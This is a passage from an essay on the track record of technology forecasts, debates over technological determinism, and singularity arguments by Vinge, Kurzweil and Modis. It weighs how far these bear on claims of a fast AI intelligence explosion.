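RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), lists artificial organs and translation programs among the successes but does not assess whether they arrived on time. The experts were sometimes too cautious. They expected population growth to slow sooner than a simple extension of the trend implied, and predicted 5.1 billion people for 2000, when the actual figure was 6.1 billion.

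In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright had eight experts grade the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with about half or less in every other field. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that the graders' favourites included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and that human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among their least favourite. About 45 per cent of the whole list came true, or 49 per cent according to Hines, a futurist who graded it again himself. Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates.

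Albright explains this by pointing out that the power of computers was already rising steadily in 1967 and their cost was already falling, so a forecaster could work out what would become affordable. That seems right, but it applies to some computing forecasts much more than others. Business computing needed little more than cheap hardware, while translation and chess also needed programs that nobody knew how to write, and forecasts for both were decades too early. Popper's distinction between the rate of progress and its content explains the difference well. Muehlhauser cautions that nobody recorded how likely these innovations seemed to other experts in 1967. Perhaps the forecasts about computers were simply easier.

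Other studies suggest that expertise helps less than one might hope. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the American predictions from that period had come true or were on the way, and that specialists did no better in their own fields than other people. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more reliable than predictions of change. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Simon and Newell's forecasts fit that pattern. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't explain why from their data, and that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too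 early.

### When can a trend be extended?

The economist John Kay (1998), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, thought that computing had misled people. He argued that anyone in 1966 who extrapolated from the recent pace of change would have greatly overestimated later progress in transport, materials and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. Bill Gates has similarly said that exponential improvement is rare and that computing has spoiled us.

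Cost data suggest that computing costs fell unusually fast, but that the shape of their decline was ordinary. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) collected the costs of 62 products, from transistors to beer. For each product, it hid the data after a certain year, made a forecast from the earlier data and compared it with what had happened. Many of the costs fell roughly exponentially.

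*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) ran similar tests on 53 technologies to find out how wrong such forecasts tend to be. In its simplest model, the logarithm of a cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. The shocks don't cancel out, because next year's cost starts from wherever this year's ended up. A forecaster also has to estimate the average change from limited data, and any mistake in it grows with every year of the forecast. If *K* is the typical size of a shock, *m* the number of past yearly changes in the data and *τ* the number of years ahead, the variance of the error is

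*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

If the shocks are about 10 per cent and the forecaster has five past changes, about as many as Moore had, the typical error is a factor of 1.7 in either direction after ten years and 2.7 after twenty. With twenty past changes, the twenty-year error falls to a factor of 1.9. Moore forecast components, not costs, but his error of a factor of two after ten years is about what one would expect from so few data points.

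Farmer and Lafond compare three sources of energy. The price of coal has shown no long-run trend for 150 years. Electricity from American nuclear plants became two or three times more expensive, while experts kept underestimating its cost for decades. Solar panels became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, and since 1980 their price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year. At that rate, a watt of capacity that cost 82 cents in 2013 would have cost 26 cents in 2024, but the world market price was below 15 cents. So extending a trend doesn't always mean expecting improvement, and the forecasts can be too cautious. Forecasts based on S-curves can be too cautious as well. In 2005 Modis fitted one to the number of internet users and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92 per cent and still rising.

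These studies include only products with at least several years of continuous data, which leaves out most of those that failed early. No breeder reactor or Moon rocket, for example, stayed in production long enough to have such a cost curve. This limitation matters for arguments about an intelligence explosion.

The other limitation is that the data do not clearly show what causes the improvement. Nagy and colleagues compared a general version of Moore's law, in which costs fall with time, with a rule that the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, in which costs fall as factories make more units. Under the first rule, costs fall whatever people do, which is the self-propulsion premise, but under Wright's they stop falling when people stop buying. The two rules predicted almost equally well, with Wright's slightly ahead, because production usually grows exponentially too.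 For example, if cumulative production doubles every four years and cost halves every eight, then cost also falls by 29 per cent with each doubling of production, and both rules fit the data perfectly. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one rule makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar one.

Only an interruption in production growth could distinguish the two rules, and Nagy and colleagues note that production rarely fell much for the products in their data. When sales and budgets have grown throughout a trend, the data can't show how the trend would behave without that growth.

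## Historians of technology against technological determinism, 1967–2015

Historians can study cases that cost data mostly leave out, in which buyers lost interest, governments changed their minds or a promising design lost to a rival. Between the 1960s and the 2010s, most historians and sociologists who studied such cases turned against technological determinism. An economist made the best defence of it early in that period.

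### One grand avenue

The American economist Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. He found in it the claims that technology develops in a fixed order and that each stage imposes a certain kind of society.

On the order of development he was bold. Technology, he argued, follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", so a society can't reach the steam-mill before it has been through the hand-mill, or nuclear power before electricity. He offered three pieces of evidence:

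- Inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time.
- Technology makes no sudden leaps. Nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700.
- Scientists can predict in general terms what technology will be capable of in 25 or even 50 years.

He also suggested two causes. People can't build things far beyond their knowledge, or things their workshops are unable to make. James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton, for example, struggled to fit the piston of their steam engine to its cylinder. A new machine may also require many other industries to change their products, and that takes capital, which builds up slowly.

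The proposed causes of technological determinism are more convincing than the evidence for it. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office. Both had been trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire, which telegraph companies badly wanted. The coincidence shows that the telephone didn't depend on either man, but not that anyone would have invented it without an industry willing to pay. The record of prediction is also mixed, since the experts RAND questioned in 1964 were right about satellites but wrong about fusion and a Moon base.

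Even if technologies develop in a fixed order, the next one may never come. Heilbroner gave the example of interchangeable parts, which the French and then the English introduced, but which failed to take root in either country for lack of government interest or customers. They succeeded in America, where the government supported them and labour was expensive. Heilbroner settled for what William James had called "soft determinism". He thought that technology looked like an independent force mainly in one period of history, when markets and science had unleashed technical change and nobody had yet built the means to control it. In a second essay, in 1994, he gave economic motives a larger part, arguing that a new machine changes costs and people respond because they want to make money.

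His argument lends some support to the direction premise, at least for societies that want better technology, but it also counts against a fast takeoff. If technology makes no leaps, and each advance has to wait for other industries and for capital, then anyone who expects AI to pass through many stages of development in a year or two has to explain why those limits wouldn't apply.

### Rival bicycles

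The sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, used the bicycle to attack the idea that technology develops along a single path. The usual history runs from the penny-farthing, with its huge front wheel, to Lawson's Bicyclette, which had a chain driving the back wheel, and then to the modern bicycle. It treats other attempts at a safer machine, such as the Xtraordinary of 1878 and the Facile of 1879, as amusing mistakes. But manufacturers sold some of these machines, while the Bicyclette failed commercially, and cyclists of the time saw several serious rivals. The path seems straight only when a historian looks back from the design that won, which is Butterfield's criticism of Whig history applied to machines.

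Pinch and Bijker describe technological development as variation followed by selection, and argue that different groups select for different things. John Dunlop introduced the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration. Most engineers thought it a monstrosity, the public laughed at it, and sporting cyclists on high-wheelers didn't consider vibration a problem. Then someone put air tyres on a racing bicycle, and it beat all the others on the track. Racers and the public accepted the tyre, but as a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker call this "closure" by redefining the problem, and insist that it was neither natural nor logically necessary. People could have said that speed wasn't the point of a bicycle, or that a race track was a poor test of speed on ordinary roads.

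This is right about the choice of test, but the jeering crowd did not affect how fast the tyre went. Once a group has decided what it wants, physics often leaves few good ways to provide it, and most bicycles have kept roughly the same shape since the 1890s. Even then, the choice of test can matter a great deal. In 1933 Francis Faure broke the record for distance cycled in an hour on a recumbent, which the rider pedals lying back. The next year the international cycling union changed its definition of a racing bicycle to exclude recumbents, and few people have ridden one since.

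Some groups also have more influence than others over a technology's design. Klein and Kleinman object in *The Social Construction of Technology* that Pinch and Bijker's approach doesn't adequately account for social structure. Women in the 1880s would have had good reason to want a lower bicycle, but in 1885 a magazine still advised a young lady that cycling might be excusable if she couldn't get to church any other way.

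### The keyboard and the urn

Early accidents may decide which design wins, even when every buyer chooses freely. The economic historian David (1985) argued this in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, using the standard typewriter keyboard as his example. Christopher Latham Sholes and his partners arranged the letters in the early 1870s to stop the metal typebars from jamming. By the 1890s, other mechanisms had made the arrangement unnecessary, but the whole American industry adopted it then anyway. QWERTY's lead had been tiny, since there can't have been many more than 5,000 such machines in the country in 1880.

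David gives three reasons why a small lead was enough for QWERTY to become the standard. First, typists' skills had to match the machines, so businesses bought the keyboard that typists knew, and typists learned the keyboard that businesses had. Second, each new user therefore made QWERTY cheaper for the next. Third, manufacturers adapted their machines to typists, because changing the keys was easy and relearning to type was hard.

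He compares this process to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose the urn holds one red ball and one blue, and whoever draws a ball puts it back with another of the same colour. If the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to its number of balls, the mix may settle at any proportion. If the chance rises more steeply, for example with the square of the number, one colour takes over. Under the square rule, after a first red draw, the next is red with probability 4/5, then 9/10, then 16/17. The product of the whole series is about 0.54, so in more than half of all runs, every later ball has the colour of the first. An observer can be sure at the start that one colour will win, but not which. David adds that a system may also win merely because buyers expect it to, which is close to MacKenzie's account of Moore's law.

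David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which the gains from retraining typists on a keyboard patented by August Dvorak paid for the training within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that Dvorak's keyboard was better. Dvorak seems to have been involved in the Navy's tests, and a government study in 1956 found that retraining wasn't worth the cost. In *Typing Errors*, published in Reason in 1996, Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that the past influences the future but rejected the stronger claim that markets get locked in to choices that no longer make sense. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 laboratory experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for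 markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none, though people in a laboratory don't have years of habit to unlearn.

David (1999) returned to the dispute in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, maintaining that an outcome can depend on its history without being bad. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, have argued that QWERTY was no accident. Neighbouring typebars tended to jam on the early machine, so Sholes put letters side by side in the mechanism only if they rarely occur together in English. In a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain, letters on neighbouring typebars occur together 146 times with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. This shows that Sholes designed well for the machine he had. It doesn't explain why the layout outlived the jams, which is what David asked, already knowing that it was meant to prevent them.

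The evidence suggests that historical circumstances can easily determine which of several similarly good designs is adopted, but that people seldom keep using a much worse design for long. So lock-in is a good reason to doubt that technology follows a single path, but a weaker reason to expect progress to be slow.

### Systems with momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes came closest to explaining why technology so often seems to develop on its own. In a 1987 essay on large technological systems, he argued that an electricity supply includes utilities, banks, laws and engineering schools as well as generators and wires, and that people design these parts to fit one another. Edison, for example, designed his light bulb to reduce the cost of copper wiring. He wanted a high-resistance filament because it would draw less current. Energy loss in a wire rises with the square of the current, so drawing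 less current would let him use thinner wires.

Systems grow unevenly, and Hughes borrowed the military term "reverse salient" for a part that has fallen behind and holds up the rest. Edison's direct current could serve customers only within a mile or so of the power station. Engineers concentrated on that problem until they solved it with alternating current, which can be sent over long distances with the help of transformers. A bottleneck therefore need not end a trend, because in a profitable system it attracts money and talent, and people often get past it, though success isn't guaranteed.

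Hughes argued that technological systems gain momentum as they grow, but do not become autonomous. His best example came from his earlier study of the German chemical industry. During the First World War, BASF built huge high-pressure plants to make ammonia for explosives and fertiliser. After the war, it looked for other uses for its equipment and engineers, and began making first wood alcohol and then petrol from coal. This petrol cost far more than petrol made from crude oil. But the company, by then part of IG Farben, had invested too much to give up easily, and in December 1933 it signed a contract in which Hitler's government guaranteed the price.

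Salaries, sunk costs and finally a dictatorship that wanted its own fuel drove the move from one high-pressure process to the next, although the chemistry alone would have looked like a smooth progression. Local politics could also shape a system from the start. The physics was the same in London and Berlin, but before 1914 Berlin relied on a handful of large power stations, while about 65 utilities supplied London from some 70 stations at ten different frequencies. London's system was fragmented because its local authorities guarded their independence.

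Hughes's concept of momentum could replace the premise that technology propels itself, which Good needs for what happens after the first ultraintelligent machine. A company with data centres, debts and thousands of employees would have strong reasons to carry on, even if its next few results were disappointing. But momentum can run out, as Apollo's did once its sponsor lost interest.

### Where the talk of inevitability came from

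Historians of technology had told stories of progress too. In *Technology's Storytellers* (1985), the historian John Staudenmaier examined 272 articles published over two decades in *Technology and Culture*, the leading journal in his field. Very few dealt with technologies that had failed. Researchers who study only successes can't find out what caused them, because they never learn whether the failures had the same features.

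Merritt Roe Smith's essay in *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), a collection of thirteen essays he edited with Leo Marx, traces how technological determinism spread through American culture and reached the wider public. Thomas Jefferson and Benjamin Franklin welcomed machines as a means to a free and virtuous republic. By the 1870s, popular prints showed railways and telegraph wires advancing across the continent as if nobody had decided to build them, and in the twentieth century advertisers took up the theme. The guidebook to the 1933 Chicago World's Fair carried the slogan "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Conforms". Many of these claims came from people with something to sell, which is a reason to check them, though some may still be right.

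In *Technology*, Leo Marx (2010) blames the word "technology" itself, calling it a "hazardous concept". English speakers began to use it in its present sense only around the start of the twentieth century, when inventions had grown into systems such as railways, which combine machines with companies, investors and laws. Using a single noun for all of this makes it easy to treat "technology" as something that acts. One remedy is to rewrite such claims to say who acts. "AI will design better AI" becomes "companies will run AI systems on their computers to design better ones, and will then pay to build and run those". The claim may still be true, but the new wording makes clear that it depends on companies' decisions.

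Scholars have persuaded one another to reject technological determinism much more than they have persuaded anyone else. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who observed about 25 years earlier that nearly all people outside the field believe they must scramble to keep up with developments beyond anyone's control.

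### Inventions and what people use

In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), David Edgerton argued that most historians, including critics of determinism, still wrote about inventions when they should have written about the things people used. The German army, for example, used more horses in the Second World War than in the First. Its V-2 rocket, developed under von Braun, was a triumph of engineering, but more people died making it than were killed by it. Around 2000, the world was making more than twice as many bicycles a year as cars.

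Edgerton also proposed a stricter way to measure an invention's importance, by comparing it with the best alternative. If a new railway gets people to town in an hour, and a bus would take an hour and ten minutes, the railway saves them ten minutes, however long the walk would have been. For AI, this means comparing researchers who use AI systems with similar researchers who don't. The share of code that AI systems write is a poor substitute for this comparison, because people might have written much of that code almost as quickly, or not needed it.

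The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related case about nations in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), which challenges the standard view that countries rise by dominating innovation in new industries. According to *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of his later book, the consequence for the United States and China is that spreading AI through the economy over many decades would matter more than inventing it first.

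None of this shows that an intelligence explosion would be slow. Recursive self-improvement requires only that the small group of people who build AI adopt it quickly. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would delay the social effects, but it would slow self-improvement only by reducing its funding.

### A direction without a purpose

In 2015 Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, tried to rescue a limited form of determinism. He thought that its critics had won too easily, by attacking a version that hardly anyone held. His own version, which he called military-economic adaptationism, resembles natural selection:

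1. States and companies differ in the technologies they use and in how they organise themselves around them.
2. Some of these arrangements make their owners richer or stronger in war.
3. Competitors without them lose customers, territory or independence, unless they copy the winners.
4. So the effective arrangements spread, whether or not anyone wanted that outcome.

This gives technology a direction but no purpose, and the direction doesn't have to be good. Judging by their skeletons, early farmers were often shorter and sicker than the foragers around them. But farming fed more people from the same land, and farmers gradually displaced foragers across most of the world.

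Dafoe's mechanism is also compatible with much of what the sociologists found, because they studied technology at a different scale. Competition between states had little effect on whether the Facile or the Bicyclette bicycle sold, but over a century it made railways and rifles necessary for every great power.

Japan's history shows when pressure from rivals makes a state adopt new technology. Japanese armies used guns on a large scale in the late sixteenth century. After the Tokugawa shoguns ended the civil wars, they restricted gun-making, and with no strong enemy at home or nearby, Japan could let its weapons fall behind Europe's for two hundred years. American steam warships arrived in 1853, and within twenty years a new government had a conscript army, a telegraph and a railway. The pressure depends on rivals who can do real harm, an advantage large enough to matter, and the lack of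 any authority that could hold everyone back. It also varies over time. According to a study summarised by PoliSciData, countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more states.

People can also feel this pressure when the rival barely exists, so governments, unlike natural selection, can act on a competitor that isn't there. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Technology and Society describes how the letter helped start the American bomb project, although the Germans never made a sustained effort of their own.

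Dafoe's theory is the best available replacement for the self-propulsion premise, because it explains why people might keep paying for AI even if many of them would prefer to stop. But it gives only limited support to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Competition selects among technologies that people have managed to build, so it can't ensure that the next improvement exists or is easy to find. It may also favour a cheaper system over a more intelligent one. The pressure may also be weak over short periods. *Engines of Power*, by Ding and Dafoe, argues that general technologies such as electricity have broad but delayed military effects. If a lead in AI took decades to produce an advantage in war, a country could fall a year behind without much danger, and leaders who believed this would feel less pressure to keep up.

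### Questions for an argument about AI

Some of the dispute over determinism concerns only technology's social effects. One example is Heilbroner's second claim, that machines determine how people work and who supervises them. Another is a reply he quoted himself, that engineers credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, but Japan had women office workers and hardly any typewriters. Someone could accept every such example and still expect an intelligence explosion inside a few data centres. The criticisms that bear on the speed of progress raise four questions.

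AI, like the bicycle, has a history of abandoned designs. After 1969, many researchers gave up on neural networks, the method behind today's systems. A history that shows smooth progress from the first neural networks to the present leaves out the years when they looked like a dead end. Abandoned methods could support either side of the argument about an intelligence explosion. They show that progress wasn't bound to take this route, but they may also be a stock of ideas that AI systems could test far more easily than people can.

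Hughes would explain who pays by listing organisations and their reasons for continuing. To support a claim about speed, the list has to cover the whole period of the supposed explosion, including who pays for chips and electricity after AI systems have taken over the research. If each round costs ten times as much as the last, the fourth costs a thousand times as much as the first, and a sponsor who could easily afford the first may be unable to afford the fourth.

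Pinch and Bijker's race track example should worry anyone who measures AI by its scores on standard tests, since a system can get better at the test without getting better at the work. But Good's argument has a more definite standard of improvement than there was for the bicycle. For his purposes, a machine is better if it is better at designing the next one. People who disagree about what intelligence is can still measure how long it takes to produce a successor of a given quality.

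Determinists tend to assume that nobody could stop the work towards an intelligence explosion, and believing this can help make it true. Dotson (2015) sees the belief that some technologies are unavoidable as an obstacle to democratic control over them. Dafoe's account is more useful because it identifies what a government would have to change. A country that stops alone may lose to its rivals, so stopping requires an agreement that each country can check the others are keeping. How hard that is depends on how visible the work is and how many are doing it, rather than on a law of history.

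## Arguments that read the explosion off a historical curve, 1983–2021

While historians were arguing that technology has no single path, a few writers began to treat its past course as evidence that machines would soon surpass people. These writers stated their belief about history openly, so the premise isn't hidden, but their curves still need checking.

### The word "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, often by going to infinity, as 1/*x* does when *x* approaches zero. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity". Ulam wrote that human affairs as we know them could not continue beyond it. This is his summary of the conversation, and he mentions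 neither intelligent machines nor a date.

Ulam also says that von Neumann, who knew ancient history in great detail, made forecasts by extending it into the future through "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Mathematicians can prove that only one such extension is possible, but no one can prove this about history. Ulam says that von Neumann was mostly right about the events leading to the Second World War. After 1945, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, but none came.

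Von Neumann did not take continued progress for granted either. Ulam quotes his worry that "the present curiosities in science may cease". In a 1955 essay, reprinted in Fortune's *Can We Survive Technology* (2013), von Neumann argued that the accelerating industrial revolution had been safe only while it had new territory to expand into, and that the globe was now too small.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present meaning. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own", he wrote in the magazine Omni in 1983, in a passage reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. As Fisher and Severini point out, he was surer of this outcome than of the process, which he thought was "not important" and which nobody could yet predict. That can be a reasonable position when an outcome can be reached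 in several ways, because one can be confident that some way will work without knowing which.

Ten years later, Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. Vinge admitted that the first three depended largely on better hardware, so they could all fail together. He concluded from the steady improvement of hardware that superhuman intelligence would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030.

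Even if computing power grows at a perfectly steady rate, the date when it matches the human brain's is very uncertain. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while others suspected a factor of ten billion. A thousandfold improvement takes about 10 doublings and a ten-billionfold improvement about 33. If power doubles every 18 months, computers would match the brain by 2007 on the first estimate and in about 2042 on the second. The software would still have to be written, and Vinge expected many false starts.

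Vinge also thought that hardware might level off early in the 2000s if nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, and that the singularity might then never happen. His argument therefore relied on the continuation premise, which he acknowledged could fail, but not on the direction premise. He appealed to competition rather than self-propulsion, arguing that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first, so "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". Dafoe later specified conditions that this argument needs but Vinge left out, such as rivals who can do real harm.

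Vinge used the hardware trend only to predict the first superhuman machine, and relied on Good's argument for what would follow. In a 2001 interview, he said von Neumann's idea was "not quite the same thing" as his own, because von Neumann had been talking about technological progress in general.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil used the curve for the whole journey. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, reasons roughly as follows:

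1. Evolution uses the most capable methods from one stage to create the next stage, so it speeds up.
2. Technology is a continuation of biological evolution, so it speeds up too.
3. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, improves exponentially until it has used up its potential. Its history is an S-curve.
4. A new method then takes over, and exponential growth continues.
5. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises.

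Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. One can get this figure by counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade then brings 20 years of progress, the second 40, the third 80 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. Letting the rate rise smoothly gives about 14,800. Either way, half of the century's progress comes in the 2090s, so the first few decades add little to the total, which depends heavily on whether the doubling lasts. Like Heinlein's "curve of human achievement", the total also has no measurable unit.

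Kurzweil's best evidence came from computing. He plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Moore's law covered only the last part of the graph, but speed per dollar had also improved before chips, through mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

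Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and another technology to take over. Computers kept getting cheaper, but the acceleration stopped. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch found that the speed a dollar buys in graphics processors, the chips behind modern AI, doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. That is a 64-fold improvement over fifteen years, whereas doubling every year would have given a 33,000-fold improvement. Chips improved somewhat more on AI work by using less precise arithmetic, but still far less than 33,000-fold.

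The fourth step is the weakest. New methods had taken over four times in computing, but that gave no reason to expect a fifth. Stine had noticed the same pattern in vehicles shortly before it ended. Kurzweil expected another takeover because "exponential growth is a feature of any evolutionary process", which is the direction premise stated as a law. If we deny that premise, only the continuation premise supports the fourth step. An IBM research manager had suggested a more modest explanation, that Moore's law reflected "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil knew of this explanation but preferred to see Moore's law as one case of evolution's exponential growth.

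His fifth step is more defensible, since it describes something people do. Bloom and colleagues found that chip companies did keep adding researchers. But the acceleration then depends on buyers and budgets, and an evolutionary law was supposed to work without them.

Kurzweil says that growth rates will stay finite and that progress will only appear infinite to people who haven't enhanced their minds, so his singularity is not a mathematical one. Ord's equations show that growth rates do stay finite if they increase exponentially. But Kurzweil also claims, in a passage Bess takes up in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, that the world would match the whole twentieth century's progress in 14 years and then again in 7. If each later step also takes half as long as the last, the steps take 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … = 28 years from 2000, and infinitely many centuries' worth of progress fit in before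 2028.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that Kurzweil expects AI to do everything a person can do by 2029, and people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it by 2045. Many AI developers now expect AI to match people by about 2029 or sooner, but mostly for other reasons, so that forecast can come true even if the law Kurzweil bases it on is wrong.

### How a list of milestones speeds up

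In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil extended his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang with a chart of milestones, from the first stars to the personal computer. The gaps between milestones shrink from billions of years to a few years. Much of the data came from his critic Theodore Modis.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) describes how he had made the data set. He gathered 302 milestones from about a dozen independent lists and grouped them into 28 clusters. Only one list, Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", gave dates for the whole period. Another had no dates, so Modis added them. One list consisted of his own guesses, and one source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

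He also had to turn the list into a measurement of change. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 were equally important. It follows that

change = constant ÷ gap to the next milestone.

So the rising curve contains no information about change except the shrinking gaps, and the gaps depend on what people chose to list.

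To see how much the choice matters, imagine a town where exactly one notable event happens every year for a thousand years. In 2000 a chronicler lists nine events, remembering recent ones better:

| Years before 2000 | Events that happened | Events on the list | Average gap on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–1,000 | 900 | 3 | 300 years |
| 10–100 | 90 | 3 | 30 years |
| 1–10 | 9 | 3 | 3 years |

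The list shows events coming a hundred times faster, though nothing in the town has changed. A chronicler with the same habits writing in 1900 would have found the same acceleration, peaking in that year.

Modis's list looks much like this. His milestones, in years before 2000, include the first cities and fire-making at 11,000, writing and the wheel at 4,907, Greek democracy at 2,437, the Renaissance at 539, the Industrial Revolution at 223, cars and radio at 100, and DNA and the transistor at 50. Most are roughly half as old as the one before. Modis raised the possibility himself in an afterthought. Someone had told him to add Facebook, saying it was just as important as the internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either.

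Combining many lists doesn't remove this bias, because all their authors were humans who lived at about the same time. After the first primates, the list follows the branch that led to us, through the first apes, upright walking, stone tools and *Homo sapiens*. A list centered on beetles would include other events. Choosing events this way is Whig history, and the list also mixes unrelated processes. Gravity formed the Milky Way and natural selection formed the eye, so no single condition could keep the whole trend going.

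Modis calculated that if the exponential pattern continued, the next milestones would come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with each gap about half as long as the last. By 2022 they would come every six days, and infinite change would follow within a year. Nothing like that happened. Kurzweil never endorsed those dates, but this data set implies them if it is taken at face value.

### Modis and the S-curve

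Modis preferred to fit an S-curve, in which growth is proportional both to what a process has achieved and to what remains before its ceiling. In *The Singularity Myth* (2005), his review of Kurzweil's book, he had already accused Kurzweil of "para-science" for neglecting natural laws and uncertainties.

According to Modis, Kurzweil replies that exponential trends eventually turn into S-curves, but only long after the singularity, when the change no longer matters. Kurzweil also concedes that individual technologies level off, but says that new ones replace them. Modis answers that a series of small S-curves forms a large one, which also levels off. Both men therefore expect a ceiling but disagree about how high it is.

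Past data can rarely settle this. When a process has reached a share *p* of its ceiling, the exponential curve it first followed lies above it by a fraction *p*/(1 − *p*). At 10 per cent of the ceiling, the difference is 11 per cent, which careful measurement might detect. At 1 per cent, it is about 1 per cent, well within the errors of most historical data, even though the process can still grow a hundredfold. We can therefore infer from a good exponential fit that the ceiling isn't close, but almost nothing else about it.

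Modis tried to avoid the problem with a rule of thumb. He argued that a process that has reached less than about a tenth of its ceiling can't yet have a serious effect on society, just as a seedling can still be eaten by rabbits. From this and three examples, he concluded that anything already affecting society seriously could grow at most 14-fold. Personal computers are a clear counterexample. They were already changing office work in 1985, when Intel introduced a processor with 275,000 transistors, and Apple's M1 laptop processor of 2020 has 58,000 times as many.

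His fits also depend heavily on the period he chooses. His S-curve for world population since 1900 levels off this century at no more than about ten billion, while his curve for the period since the year 0 levels off at 1.75 trillion in the year 2700. He warned that the second number was very uncertain, but the two ceilings differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so the method can't rule out much.

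Modis's forecast of a 72 per cent ceiling for American internet use proved too low, and his forecasts for other countries were further off. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) put use outside the United States and Europe at 8 per cent and expected significant growth there to take a couple of decades to begin. In 2012 he forecast that use in those countries would reach a ceiling of 33 per cent within ten years. By 2024 about two-thirds of their people were online. He had allowed for a new S-curve once poorer countries had the necessary cables and incomes, but cheap smartphones and mobile networks started it almost at once. This is the kind of replacement that Kurzweil describes.

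Modis offers a mirror image of the progress narrative, in which society steers itself away from extremes without anyone intending it. American road deaths stayed at around 24 per 100,000 people a year for decades after the 1920s, and he took this as the level that society tolerates. He writes that if Ralph Nader had not campaigned for safer cars in the 1960s, someone else would have, and that environmentalists who opposed nuclear power "behave more like puppets" of deeper forces. The road death rate has since fallen to about 12. Modis attributes the earlier part of the decline to people flying instead of driving, but seat belts, safer cars and laws against drunk driving account for much of it, and people had to campaign for those. Like technological determinists, he treats the campaigners' decisions as details.

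### Growth that reaches infinity

Some acceleration in history is real and can be seen in quantities, such as world population, that don't depend on which milestones someone chooses. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that world population over two thousand years fitted a hyperbola, and calculated that the formula would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

To compare hyperbolic with exponential growth, suppose two towns each start with one thousand people, and each takes 100 years to double. In the first, growth is exponential, and every later doubling also takes 100 years. In the second it is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before:

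| Population (thousands) | Year, exponential | Year, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 150 |
| 8 | 300 | 175 |
| 16 | 400 | 187.5 |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 199.8 |

The second town's population follows the formula 200/(200 − *t*), which has no finite value in year 200, while the first town's population is finite in every year. The two populations are hard to tell apart until year 100.

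In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer explained why population might have grown in this way. His argument runs:
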